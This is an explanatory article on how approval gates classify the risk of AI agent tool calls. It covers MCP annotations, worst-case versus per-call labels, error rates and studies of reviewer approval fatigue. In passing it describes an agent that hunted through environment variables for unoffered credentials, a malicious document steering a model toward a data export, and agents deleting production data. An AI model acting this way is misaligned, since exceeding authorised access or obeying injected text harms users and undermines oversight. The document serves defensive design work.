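# Assigning a risk class to a multi-purpose agent tool: by worst case, by typical use, or call by call

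## Why one tool can need more than one risk class

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, which are programs that read files, query databases, send mail or run commands. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on the security of coding agents, describes the usual arrangement as a loop. The model reads the conversation so far and proposes a tool with specific arguments. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the proposal and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then proposes its next step. Because the model only produces text, all access to files and networks goes through the harness, which makes it the natural place to stop a proposal before it takes effect.

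Each of these proposals is a tool call, which is a single request by an agent to run a tool. It consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the values the agent passes, such as a file path or a shell command. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) similarly defines tool calling as a structured request to execute a named function with specific parameters, and notes that such requests already transfer funds and execute code. A harmless example, from the official schema of a widely used tool standard, is a call to `get_weather` with one argument, the location New York. The call looks up information and changes nothing, whatever city the agent passes.

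Many tools are multi-purpose, meaning that some of their calls can have much more severe consequences than others. This creates a problem for any system that uses risk to decide when to ask for a person's approval. The developer can give the tool one label based on the worst it can do, give it one label based on what it usually does, or label each call separately. Most of the measurements that bear on this choice come from coding agents, which write and run software, and from the shell tools those agents use.

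Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Claude, ChatGPT and Visual Studio Code all support it. A server program lists tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The agent's software, called the client, sends calls to the server. In a July 2026 release post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits.

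### What an approval gate does with a risk class

An approval gate is the step that lets a call run, blocks it, or asks a person first. Claude Code, a coding agent, has an approval gate that Anthropic documents in detail. Users can write deny rules that block matching calls, ask rules that bring up a prompt, and allow rules that let matching calls run without one. The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Instructions in the conversation may change what the model attempts but not what the gate permits. When the gate asks, the person sees the command and can approve it once, refuse it, or in many cases approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands.

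A gate needs some basis for choosing between these outcomes. A risk class supplies one: it is a level of consequence that decides how the gate handles a call. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, a study of small language models that hand difficult steps to a larger one, uses four classes:

- R0 covers calls that only read, such as a calendar search.
- R1 covers reversible changes of low impact, such as drafting an email without sending it or renaming a file in the user's own workspace.
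- R2 covers changes that outsiders can see or that touch money or privacy, such as sending an email to an external recipient.
- R3 covers actions that destroy something or are hard to reverse, such as permanently deleting a file.

Younesi offers the scale as a research annotation and says it is not a security standard. Other designers use different classes. The examples below need only three (read-only, reversible change and destructive). The gate in these examples runs calls in the first two classes and requires approval for destructive ones. A more cautious operator might require approval for reversible changes too.

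The Model Context Protocol (MCP) classifies tools more coarsely, through annotations that a server may attach to a tool and that client software can use when deciding whether to ask for confirmation. A server uses `readOnlyHint` to declare that a tool does not modify its environment, and `destructiveHint` to declare that it may make destructive updates rather than only additive ones. If the server declares nothing, the defaults treat the tool as able to modify its environment and as possibly destructive. A client might skip the confirmation for a tool with the read-only hint and show a warning for one with the destructive hint. Under the MCP specification, clients should distrust all annotations unless they come from a trusted server, because the protocol does not ensure that they are accurate.

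The server's list includes these annotations in the tool's entry, which the client can read before the agent proposes any call. Each tool has one declaration, whatever arguments the agent later passes.

### A file manager and a shell

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal to amend MCP, describes a tool called `manage_files`. A call with the `action` argument set to `read` is completely safe, but the server must declare the whole tool destructive because other calls to it can destroy things. If the tool accepts three actions, read, move and delete, a gate can distinguish harmless calls from dangerous ones by checking that argument alone.

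A move is easy to undo if the destination is empty, but if the tool overwrites a file of the same name, the older file is lost. A developer can't tell from the call which case applies. The published scales may also disagree about moves. Younesi counts a rename inside the user's own workspace as reversible, whereas a strict reading of the MCP schema would count a move as destructive because it is not purely additive. Still, there are only three actions, so a developer could assign each one a class in a minute and debate the move afterwards.

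A shell tool is much harder to classify because nobody can write out a risk class for every possible argument. It takes a line of text and passes it to the operating system's command interpreter. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of one such tool, which gives its side effects as "anything the command does", including file creation, network calls and package installs. According to the description, the tool does not track which files a command touched. It also supports pipes and redirects, so a single argument can run several programs, with the output of one becoming the input of the next.

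The command `find build -type f` lists the files in a folder called build, but adding `-delete` makes it delete them. Claude Code's gate has a built-in set of commands that normally run without a prompt, and `find` is one of them, but a `find` command with `-delete` triggers a prompt. So a gate can sometimes determine from a shell command's text what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't work for a command such as `make clean`, which deletes whatever the project's own build file specifies.

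Splitting multi-purpose tools into narrow ones only partly solves the problem. Replacing `manage_files` with separate tools for reading, moving and deleting would give each a label that fits reasonably well, and this is often sensible where developers control the tools. It doesn't help with the shell, which is useful to a coding agent because it can run whatever program the task needs. Younesi's examples are fairly narrow functions for calendars, email and files, but their class still varies with the arguments. For example, the same function handles a bulk delete with a tight filter and one with no filter. Younesi therefore assigns the class to the call, meaning the tool plus its arguments, rather than to the tool's name.

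### Three ways to label the same five calls

A worst-case label is one risk class for the whole tool, based on the most dangerous thing the tool can do. A typical-use label is also one class for the whole tool, but it is based on what the tool's calls usually do. With per-call labels, the system assigns each call its own risk class, based on the call's arguments and sometimes its context.

The table shows how all three methods classify five sample calls, assuming that most calls to both tools only read or make reversible changes, the destination of the move is empty, and the per-call labeller makes no mistakes.

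| Call | Consequence | Worst-case label | Typical-use label | Per-call label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `manage_files`: read `notes.txt` | read-only | asks | runs | runs |
| `manage_files`: move `notes.txt` to `archive/` | reversible change | asks | runs | runs |
| `manage_files`: delete `notes.txt` | destructive | asks | runs | asks |
| shell: `find build -type f` | read-only | asks | runs | runs |
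| shell: `find build -type f -delete` | destructive | asks | runs | asks |

The per-call column looks good because of the last assumption. In practice, someone has to write rules that check each call's arguments, or pay for a model to check them, and either can be wrong. A label for the whole tool only has to be set once, and a cleverly worded argument can't change it.

### Over-gating and under-gating

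A gate can fail in two directions. Over-gating is stopping or questioning calls that are harmless. Under-gating is letting harmful calls run without a check. Each has a rate that measures it:

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless calls that the gate flags.
- The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful calls that the gate lets through.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the same pair of measures for a gate that blocks calls by itself. For a gate that prompts a person instead, each prompt counts as a flag.

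Suppose the user wanted neither of the two deletions in the table. Under the worst-case label, the gate flags all three harmless calls and both harmful ones, for a false-positive rate of 100% and a miss rate of zero. Under the typical-use label, it flags nothing, so it has no false positives and a miss rate of 100%. Any gate that decides by a fixed label alone must flag either every call to a given tool or none of them. Flagging a random half of the calls would, on average, flag half the harmless ones and miss half the harmful ones. To do better than that on a single tool, the gate needs some information about the individual call.

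The problem is smaller across a whole set of tools, because some tools carry about the same risk on every call and a fixed label suits them. Giving every tool a worst-case label has drawbacks mainly for the multi-purpose ones, especially those whose calls are nearly all harmless.

The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. In a hypothetical session of 1,000 calls, ten of them harmful, a gate with a false-positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 10% flags 99 of the 990 harmless calls and nine of the ten harmful ones. The user sees 108 prompts, and only one in twelve concerns a harmful call. A false-positive rate that sounds low can still produce many needless prompts. These waste time, and reviewers also tend to look less closely as prompts pile up, which is known as approval fatigue.

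### Danger and authorisation

So far "harmful" has covered both how dangerous a call is and whether the user authorised it, which are separate matters. Danger depends on what the call does, such as whether it deletes something and whether that can be recovered, while authorisation depends on what the user asked for. Deleting the same files can be exactly what one task requires and a disaster in another, as Wu and colleagues observe, though the risk class is the same in both cases.

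Anthropic's instructions for its automatic gate separate the rules about an action's real-world impact from the rules about how to read the user's intent. Under the intent rules, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch delete. The user asked for a tidier repository, but the agent chose the method and extent itself, and the gate treats such choices as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

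An action can also be unauthorised even when it is unlikely to destroy anything. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Most scales would class a text search as read-only because it changes nothing, but the user had not offered those credentials, and they might have belonged to a different task. The Model Context Protocol project makes a related point that the safety of an email search tool depends on what else the agent can do in the same session, because an agent that can read private messages might also send them elsewhere.

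Technical permission is another separate question. An agent usually acts with the user's credentials, which may rightly be broad. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) considers a case in which a user asks for a summary and a malicious document then steers the model into proposing a data export. The credential allows both actions, so checking the credential alone cannot distinguish them. The model's confidence doesn't establish authorisation either. In Younesi's system, a low estimated chance of error can keep a step on the local model, but the application's own policy must still authorise the step.

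*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a gate apply fixed prohibitions first, such as a ban on sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval. No risk score may override these prohibitions. If they permit an action, the score then determines whether it needs an extra approval or more logging. On this view, a risk class determines how much scrutiny a call should get, but a low class is not evidence that anyone wanted the call.

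The distinction also changes the error rates. Suppose the user had asked the agent to empty the build folder. The last call in the table is just as destructive, but it now does what the user asked, so we count it as harmless. That makes four harmless calls and one harmful one. Per-call labelling still triggers a prompt for both deletions, so its false-positive rate rises from zero to 25%. The extra prompt may not be a mistake, since many people would want to confirm a deletion they had requested, if only to check the path. But a researcher who counts dangerous calls and one who counts unauthorised calls will report different rates for the same gate on the same session.

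## Labelling a tool by the most dangerous thing it can do

A worst-case label follows from one rule: the tool's risk class is the highest class that any of its possible calls can have. If A is the set of all arguments the tool accepts, then

`class(tool) = max { class(tool, a) : a in A }`

`manage_files` can read, move and delete files. Reading is classed as read-only, moving as a reversible change and deleting as destructive, so the tool as a whole is classed as destructive. This rule requires the classes to be ranked by danger, because a tool gets the highest class of any call it can make.

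Labelling a tool by its worst case guarantees that no call has a higher risk class than the tool, because the label is the maximum over every call the agent can make. A gate that relies on the label may be too strict for a particular call, but never too lenient. An attacker who controls the arguments can't change this, because the gate doesn't use them. The guarantee covers only how dangerous a call is, not whether the user authorised it.

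The guarantee holds only if the developer's list of possible calls is complete. Someone who classes a file tool as reversible because it only reads and moves files has forgotten that a move can overwrite an older file. The guarantee also requires whoever declares the class to be honest and to keep the declaration accurate when the code changes.

### The high water mark

US federal agencies have had the same rule for their computer systems since 2004, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, usually cited as FIPS 199. An agency first gives each type of information on a system three ratings of low, moderate or high, for the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability. For each of the three, the system then takes the highest rating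 among its information types, which the standard calls the "high water mark".

In one worked example, a system for large purchases holds sensitive contract information, which the managers rate moderate for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. It also holds routine administrative information, which they rate low on all three. The system as a whole gets the same ratings as the contract information, however much routine information it holds.

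A second example shows how an incomplete list of information types can produce too low a rating. A power plant's control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. It contains sensor data and routine administrative information. The sensor data is rated high for integrity and availability, but its confidentiality doesn't matter. The administrative information is rated low for confidentiality, so the system's maximum for confidentiality is also low. The plant's managers raise it to moderate because a breach could also disclose how the system itself works, which neither information type covers. In a footnote, NIST acknowledges that running programs need protection too, but assumes for simplicity that the information types already give the worst case, which they don't for the power plant.

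NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) applies the high water mark a second time, across the three ratings, so a system with even one high rating is a high-impact system. The standard's reason is that confidentiality, integrity and availability depend on one another, so compromising one usually ends up affecting the others. The overall level determines which of three baseline sets of security controls the agency starts from and may then tailor to its needs.

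The comparison with agents fails because a high rating interrupts work less on a government system. There, the rating mostly affects which controls the agency sets up and maintains. A clerk using a high-impact system doesn't have to justify opening a routine file each time. When an agent's tool has an approval gate, a high label triggers a prompt on every call.

### MCP's four hints

The Model Context Protocol has had tool annotations since its March 2025 revision. Two of the four, the read-only and destructive hints, are directly relevant to the risk class. The protocol's schema gives each of the four a default value for servers that leave it out.

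| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates, not only additive ones | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true |

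The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only. The last two hints serve somewhat different purposes from the first two. A client can use the idempotent hint to decide whether to retry a failed call, and the open-world hint to decide whether to check the tool's output for hostile text.

The first two, as worded, follow the maximum rule. A tool counts as read-only if none of its calls modifies anything, and as destructive if any of them may destroy something, so one destructive operation is enough to make the whole tool destructive and not read-only. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, which apply to tools that developers want to publish for ChatGPT users, explicitly require developers to set the destructive hint if a tool can cause irreversible outcomes "even in only select modes", through default parameters or through indirect side effects.

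All four defaults are pessimistic, which protects users when developers forget to annotate their tools. It doesn't protect them from developers who lie, because a server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files.

Contributors raised that problem while reviewing the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The MCP project describes the outcome as a compromise. Clients must treat hints as untrusted by default, but a client that has some knowledge of a server may choose how far to rely on its hints.

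Hosmer's position is hard to reject when a client knows nothing about the server. A server that wrongly calls a tool read-only lets harmful calls through, whereas wrongly calling it destructive only causes needless prompts. Since the default is already the top class, only a hint that lowers the class could change the client's behaviour, and the client has no grounds to accept it. So the client has to treat every tool on that server as destructive. The current version of the schema comes close to this view, since under it clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

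Annotations become useful when the client has some other reason to trust the server. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login can let the annotations decide which calls need approval. Someone who has installed an unknown server from the internet can treat them only as information. According to the Model Context Protocol project, most clients don't make this distinction and assume that a user who installs a server trusts it. Whether the server is honest then depends on how carefully the user chose it.

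Many servers also ship without annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Even Everything, the example server that MCP's maintainers offer to developers, had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the maintainers merged olaservo's (2026) *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*. Anthropic says missing annotations are the most common problem with servers submitted to its directory and account for 30% of rejections. A client that applies the defaults will prompt the user for every call to an unannotated tool, but if it relaxes them to reduce prompts, it loses the guarantee they provide.

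### What the maximum hides

A shell can run any command that the operating system can, including those that wipe a disk. Its worst case therefore puts it in the top risk class, and every call gets that class, whether it lists a folder or deletes one. The same happens with a database tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, includes an example called `execute_sql`, whose `query` argument takes a query in SQL, the standard database language. SQL can look up a customer's address or delete the whole customer table.

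A worst-case label describes the tool correctly, but it can't help a gate distinguish between calls to that tool, because they all get the same label. If one shell call in fifty deletes something, one approval prompt in fifty will be about a deletion, the same proportion as if the gate had no risk classes and asked about every call. Adding more classes doesn't help, because the shell still gets the top one.

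Labelling tools by their worst case can give every tool on a server the same label. Excel MCP Server's *Claude MCPB Submission Guide* notes that all 22 of the server's tools have the destructive hint set. Claude always prompts for destructive tools from its directory, so under these labels a call that reads one cell would bring up the same kind of prompt as a call that deletes a worksheet. No unsafe tool has been labelled safe, but the hint no longer distinguishes any of the 22 tools from the others.

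The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives each tool one fixed set of hints, so they can't vary from call to call. SamMorrowDrums's proposal would let a server refine them for an individual call, and an interest group in the MCP project is considering whether run-time annotations belong in the protocol.

### Who assigns the labels, and how well

The accuracy of a worst-case label depends on the judgement of whoever assigns it. A developer with only a few tools can read their code, but an operator who connects an agent to dozens of servers will more likely have only the name, description and input schema that the servers publish for each tool.

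*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mainly studies how people use permission rules, but it also tests whether a language model can label tools from that information. Yan built a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and an MCP server. When the proxy first encounters a tool, it has Claude Sonnet 5 label the tool by the kinds of action it can perform (such as reading, deleting, sending or spending), by the sensitivity of the data it handles, and by whether it affects anything outside the user's own environment. A tool can have several action labels. The proxy stores the labels and applies the user's rules whenever the agent calls the tool. If several rules match, it follows the most restrictive one. This extends the maximum rule to the user's rules.

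To test the labelling, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled each tool by the strongest capabilities that its published information indicated. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 for the action labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. The labellers didn't run the tools or read their source code, so the test can measure how well the model reads a description but not whether the description is true.

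Yan used 20 of the tools to improve the model's instructions, then froze the instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model's full set of action labels matched the human set exactly for 69.0% of these tools. On a looser measure that compares only the main action, agreement was 90.0%. The model matched the human labels for data sensitivity on 77.8% of the tools and for outside effects on 86.9%.

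Simpler methods did worse. The table covers all 120 tools, including the 20 Yan used to refine the instructions, so the model's exact score is a little higher here.

| Method | Exact match | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the name, description and schema | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Search for action words such as "delete" | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Assign a broad scope (read, write or admin) | 16.7% | 75.8% |
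| Copy the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The model also labelled difficult tools inconsistently. Yan had it label ten difficult tools and ten clear ones ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels from one run to the next. The proxy stores the first answer it receives, so two users could keep different labels for the same difficult tool.

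Yan then simulated a user banning a category of action with a "never" rule. The rule let through 14% of the tools that belonged to the banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of those that didn't. The miss rate is higher than the 90% agreement on the main action might suggest, probably in part because secondary labels matter here. If a tool mainly edits records but can also delete them, and the model leaves out the second label, a ban on deletion won't stop it. These rates count tools, not calls, so a mislabelled tool gets past the ban every time the agent uses it.

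If the model's confidence in a classification is below 0.6, the proxy falls back to asking the user about the call instead of relying on the labels. With this fallback on, the share of banned tools that could run without any review fell from 14% to 11%, while unnecessary prompts rose from 4% to 7%. The three-point rise in unnecessary prompts represents more tools than the three-point fall in errors, because most tools don't belong to any given category. The fallback couldn't do much more because the model was rarely unsure. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the threshold, and some of the tools with unstable labels stayed above it. The fallback also weakens a "never" rule, because the user gets a prompt they might approve instead of a block.

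Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. Yan tested only ordinary tools, not ones with names or descriptions written to mislead the model. But the cases were chosen to be hard, so the error rates could well be lower for an average collection of tools.

A larger labelling effort had similar trouble. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 6,108 tools a risk level from 1 to 5, explicitly leaving aside particular calls and the environment in which a tool runs. Three AI systems proposed a level from each tool's name and description. The researchers took the median when the proposals were one level apart and chose the level themselves when the gap was larger. A human expert who hadn't seen the results then labelled 150 randomly chosen tools, matching the released level exactly for 60.0% of them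 and within one level for 77.3%. The large disagreements were mostly over tools whose descriptions were vague about access to personal, financial or health data, for which the expert chose the more cautious level.

The median doesn't preserve the worst-case guarantee, though it is a reasonable estimate of typical opinion. If two systems miss a dangerous use and the third spots it, the median discards the correct answer. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) describe a benchmark whose tools were labelled by two people as low, medium or high risk. When the two disagreed, the tool got the higher level. One disagreement was over `update_event`, a calendar function that could make a minor change, such as moving a meeting, or move a legal deadline.

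Iyer and Babu justify this by arguing that too high a label only adds an authorisation step, whereas too low a label can give the agent a capability that nobody authorised. Whether that argument holds for an approval gate depends on how burdensome the extra step is. In their system, a risky tool stays hidden from the agent until a trusted source has established some fact, such as the confirmed recipient of an email, and a single confirmation can be enough to make the tool available. If the extra step is a prompt on every call, as it would be for a shell under a worst-case label, "only" understates the burden. They acknowledge that their labels also miss risk that arises from a combination of tools.

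### Splitting a tool until each part has one class

A developer who controls a tool can avoid much of this loss by splitting the tool into parts. If all calls to a part have the same risk class, the part's worst-case label is correct for every call.

With three risk classes, a developer needs to split a tool into no more than three parts, however many operations it has. Merging operations harms the labels only when the operations belong to different classes. A developer could put listing, searching and reading files into one tool without affecting any label, because all three are read-only.

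Both large directories of MCP tools now require developers to split some multi-purpose tools. Anthropic, which runs a directory of connectors for Claude, rejects any tool that accepts both read-only and write web requests. Its example of an unacceptable tool is a catch-all `api_request` with a `method` parameter. The developer must provide a read-only tool and at least one separate write tool, and ideally separate ones for creating, updating and deleting. Explaining in the description which operations are safe isn't enough. In Claude, tools annotated as read-only can run without a confirmation for each call, while those annotated as destructive always require it.

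OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which cover the directory that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex share, go further. Developers must expose each operation as a separate tool with its own description, schema and annotations, and must explicitly set the read-only, destructive and open-world hints to true or false. OpenAI also forbids pairing a tool that lets the model look up operations with a generic tool that executes them, if the pair gives access to operations that the developer hasn't submitted individually for review.

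GitHub offers a read-only mode for its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, and about 17% of users have it switched on. The MCP project describes this mode as the closest thing in production to letting users filter tools by annotation. A read-only mode also benefits from keeping reading and writing in separate tools. If one tool did both, the server would have to withhold its harmless read functions too, or check the arguments of each call.

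Splitting a tool can't add a distinction that the labels lack. MCP's hints have no equivalent of Younesi's class for reversible changes. Anthropic asks for the destructive hint on tools that modify or delete data. OpenAI lets a tool that writes data omit the hint only if its changes are purely additive, and being able to undo an action isn't enough. A separate tool for renaming files would therefore probably get the same hint as one for deleting them.

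Splitting a tool also can't ensure that its developer declares honestly what each part does. Anthropic scans new submissions automatically and by default lists those that pass. Reviewers test how each tool functions only for the smaller group of connectors that Anthropic selects for verification, and tools run the same way whether or not they are verified. OpenAI periodically fetches tool definitions from published servers and holds back changed ones until they pass automated checks. But it stores only the definitions, and calls go to the developer's live server. A developer could therefore change what a read-only tool does without changing its description, and comparing definitions would not reveal the change.

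### The pull towards fewer, broader tools

Developers also have reasons to combine tools. A client normally puts the definitions of the available tools into the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds. Ten narrow tools take up more space there than one broad tool, and they give the model more options to choose from. Iyer and Babu, like Li and colleagues, build on research on choosing a short list of suitable tools from a large library, which would hardly be necessary if models coped well with thousands of definitions at once.

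The lookup-and-execute pattern that OpenAI restricts solves this problem. A server can offer hundreds of operations through two definitions, one for finding an operation and one for running it. However, a gate that identifies tools by name treats all those operations as one tool, whose worst-case label is that of the most dangerous operation. Such broad designs are evidently popular, because Anthropic organises its developer checklist around the most common reasons for rejection, and the ban on mixing reading and writing comes first.

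Code-execution tools are the extreme case of a multi-purpose tool. The agent writes a short program, and the tool runs it. One program can read a hundred files, filter them and write a summary, which would otherwise take a long series of separate calls. The gate receives one call whose argument is code. The developer has no list of operations to divide by class, because the agent composes them as it goes. The shell tools of coding agents have the same problem, and the directory rules don't cover shell tools built into the agent, because those rules apply only to what outside developers submit.

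A developer can still limit what the tool is able to do, whatever text the agent passes. If `execute_sql` connects to the database through a read-only account, an instruction to drop a table will fail. The agent can pass the same arguments as before, but none of them can do more than read data, so the developer can accurately label the tool read-only. A second tool with a more powerful account can handle the writes. The same approach works for a shell if the operating system confines it to a sandbox, an environment in which commands can't change the user's files or reach the network.

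The Model Context Protocol project likewise recommends sandboxes and network controls to anyone who needs a firm guarantee, and reports that developers of autonomous agents tend to rely on sandboxing because they regard confirmations as friction. But a coding agent can't do all its work in a confined shell, because installing a package usually requires the network and editing a program means changing the user's files. For that work it needs a shell with wider powers, and labelling that shell by its worst case again puts every command in the top class.

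## How reviewers respond when most prompts are harmless

If a shell is classed by its worst case, every command triggers a prompt. This protects the user only if the reviewer notices the few prompts for dangerous commands.

### How many prompts concern a harmful call

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, five of them harmful, and the gate prompts a reviewer for every call. One prompt in 200 then concerns a harmful call. If the harmful calls come at random, a reviewer who answers 50 prompts in an afternoon has a 78% chance of seeing no harmful calls.

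For a gate that asks about only some calls, let `p` be the share of calls that are harmful, `f` the gate's false-positive rate and `m` its miss rate. The share of its alarms that are true is

`share of true alarms = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]`

The numerator is the share of all calls that are harmful and flagged by the gate, and the denominator is the share of all calls that the gate flags. A gate that flags every call has `f = 1` and `m = 0`, so the formula reduces to `p`. The table applies the formula to the same 1,000 calls.

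| Gate | Harmful calls flagged | Harmless calls flagged | Share of true alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every call | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| 10% false positives, 10% missed | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4.3% |
| 10% false positives, none missed | 5 | 99.5 | 4.8% |
| 1% false positives, 10% missed | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |

Because harmful calls are rare, catching all of them instead of nine in ten barely increases the share of flagged calls that are harmful. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% increases that share about sevenfold. A fixed label gives every call to a tool the same risk class, so it can't make this improvement within a single tool.

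Five in 1,000 is only an illustration. The real figure depends on the agent, the task and what one counts as harmful.

### Approval rates of 93% and 97%

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automatic gate would replace most of those prompts. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

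The rate alone doesn't prove that. In the example above, a reviewer who read every prompt and never made a mistake would approve 995 of the 1,000 calls, or 99.5%. A reviewer who approved 97% would refuse six times as many calls as were harmful. An approval rate depends both on how many calls are harmless and on how many of the harmful ones the reviewer catches, so we can't work out either from the rate alone. The rate may have risen from 93% to 97% because users became less careful, because agents proposed fewer bad calls, or because the mix of users and prompts changed.

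Anthropic's data on plans is a more useful comparison. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But a plan gives people more to disagree with. A user might reject one because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention a requirement, whereas few people have an opinion about a request to list a directory. Plans also come up less often than permission prompts, which can number in the hundreds a day.

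Testing whether reviewers notice dangerous commands requires showing them a command known to be dangerous and recording what they do.

### A test with 1,053 paid testers

A research vendor working for Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

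The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier behind its automatic gate, a language model that evaluates each call. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only six that testers had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
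| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this test, testers rarely caught commands that the classifier missed. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. Having both check every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse as their sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they missed so many. They may not have understood the commands, may have brought the habit of approving from their own work, or may not have cared much what happened in a test environment.

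The last possibility is a serious weakness of the study. Testers had no files to lose, and approving an alarming command in a disposable environment can be reasonable. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

The design also measures only whether dangerous commands were stopped. Each tester saw one such command, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked in the same sessions, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

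Finally, the study comes from Anthropic, which sells the classifier, and appears in a post explaining why the classifier is becoming the default. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking someone to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks through hostile text.

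Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic gate. These users had something at stake, but they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions aren't typical of all sessions.

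The 13.6% comes from people who were answering mostly harmless prompts while trying to get something else done, so it doesn't measure how well a careful person would do. Most people do encounter approval gates under those conditions. In its March post, Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

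### What developers say about their own reviewing

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could select more than one answer.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
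| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check write, delete and privilege requests more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

Salerno and colleagues think the share of people who have become less careful is probably an underestimate, because it is self-reported. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but kept getting similar requests and "stopped caring". Another found careful reading exhausting. A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Deadlines also matter. One developer with three hours to deliver something said they wouldn't read anything and would just test the result and ship it.

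The most relevant figure for risk classes is the 76.6% of these developers who say they already sort requests by danger, giving a deletion more attention than a read. In effect, they label each call themselves. A worst-case label gives every call to a tool the same class, so they still have to read each command to judge how carefully to check it.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. People may overestimate how carefully they read, or they may have answered accurately but adjust their care to the setting. The survey by Salerno and colleagues offers some evidence for the second explanation. In it, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Both answers suggest that reviewers would seem less careful in a disposable test environment than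 they are at work, though the difference is probably too small to make 13.6% reassuring.

Even careful people may not be careful with prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't reveal everything the agent did, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished program.

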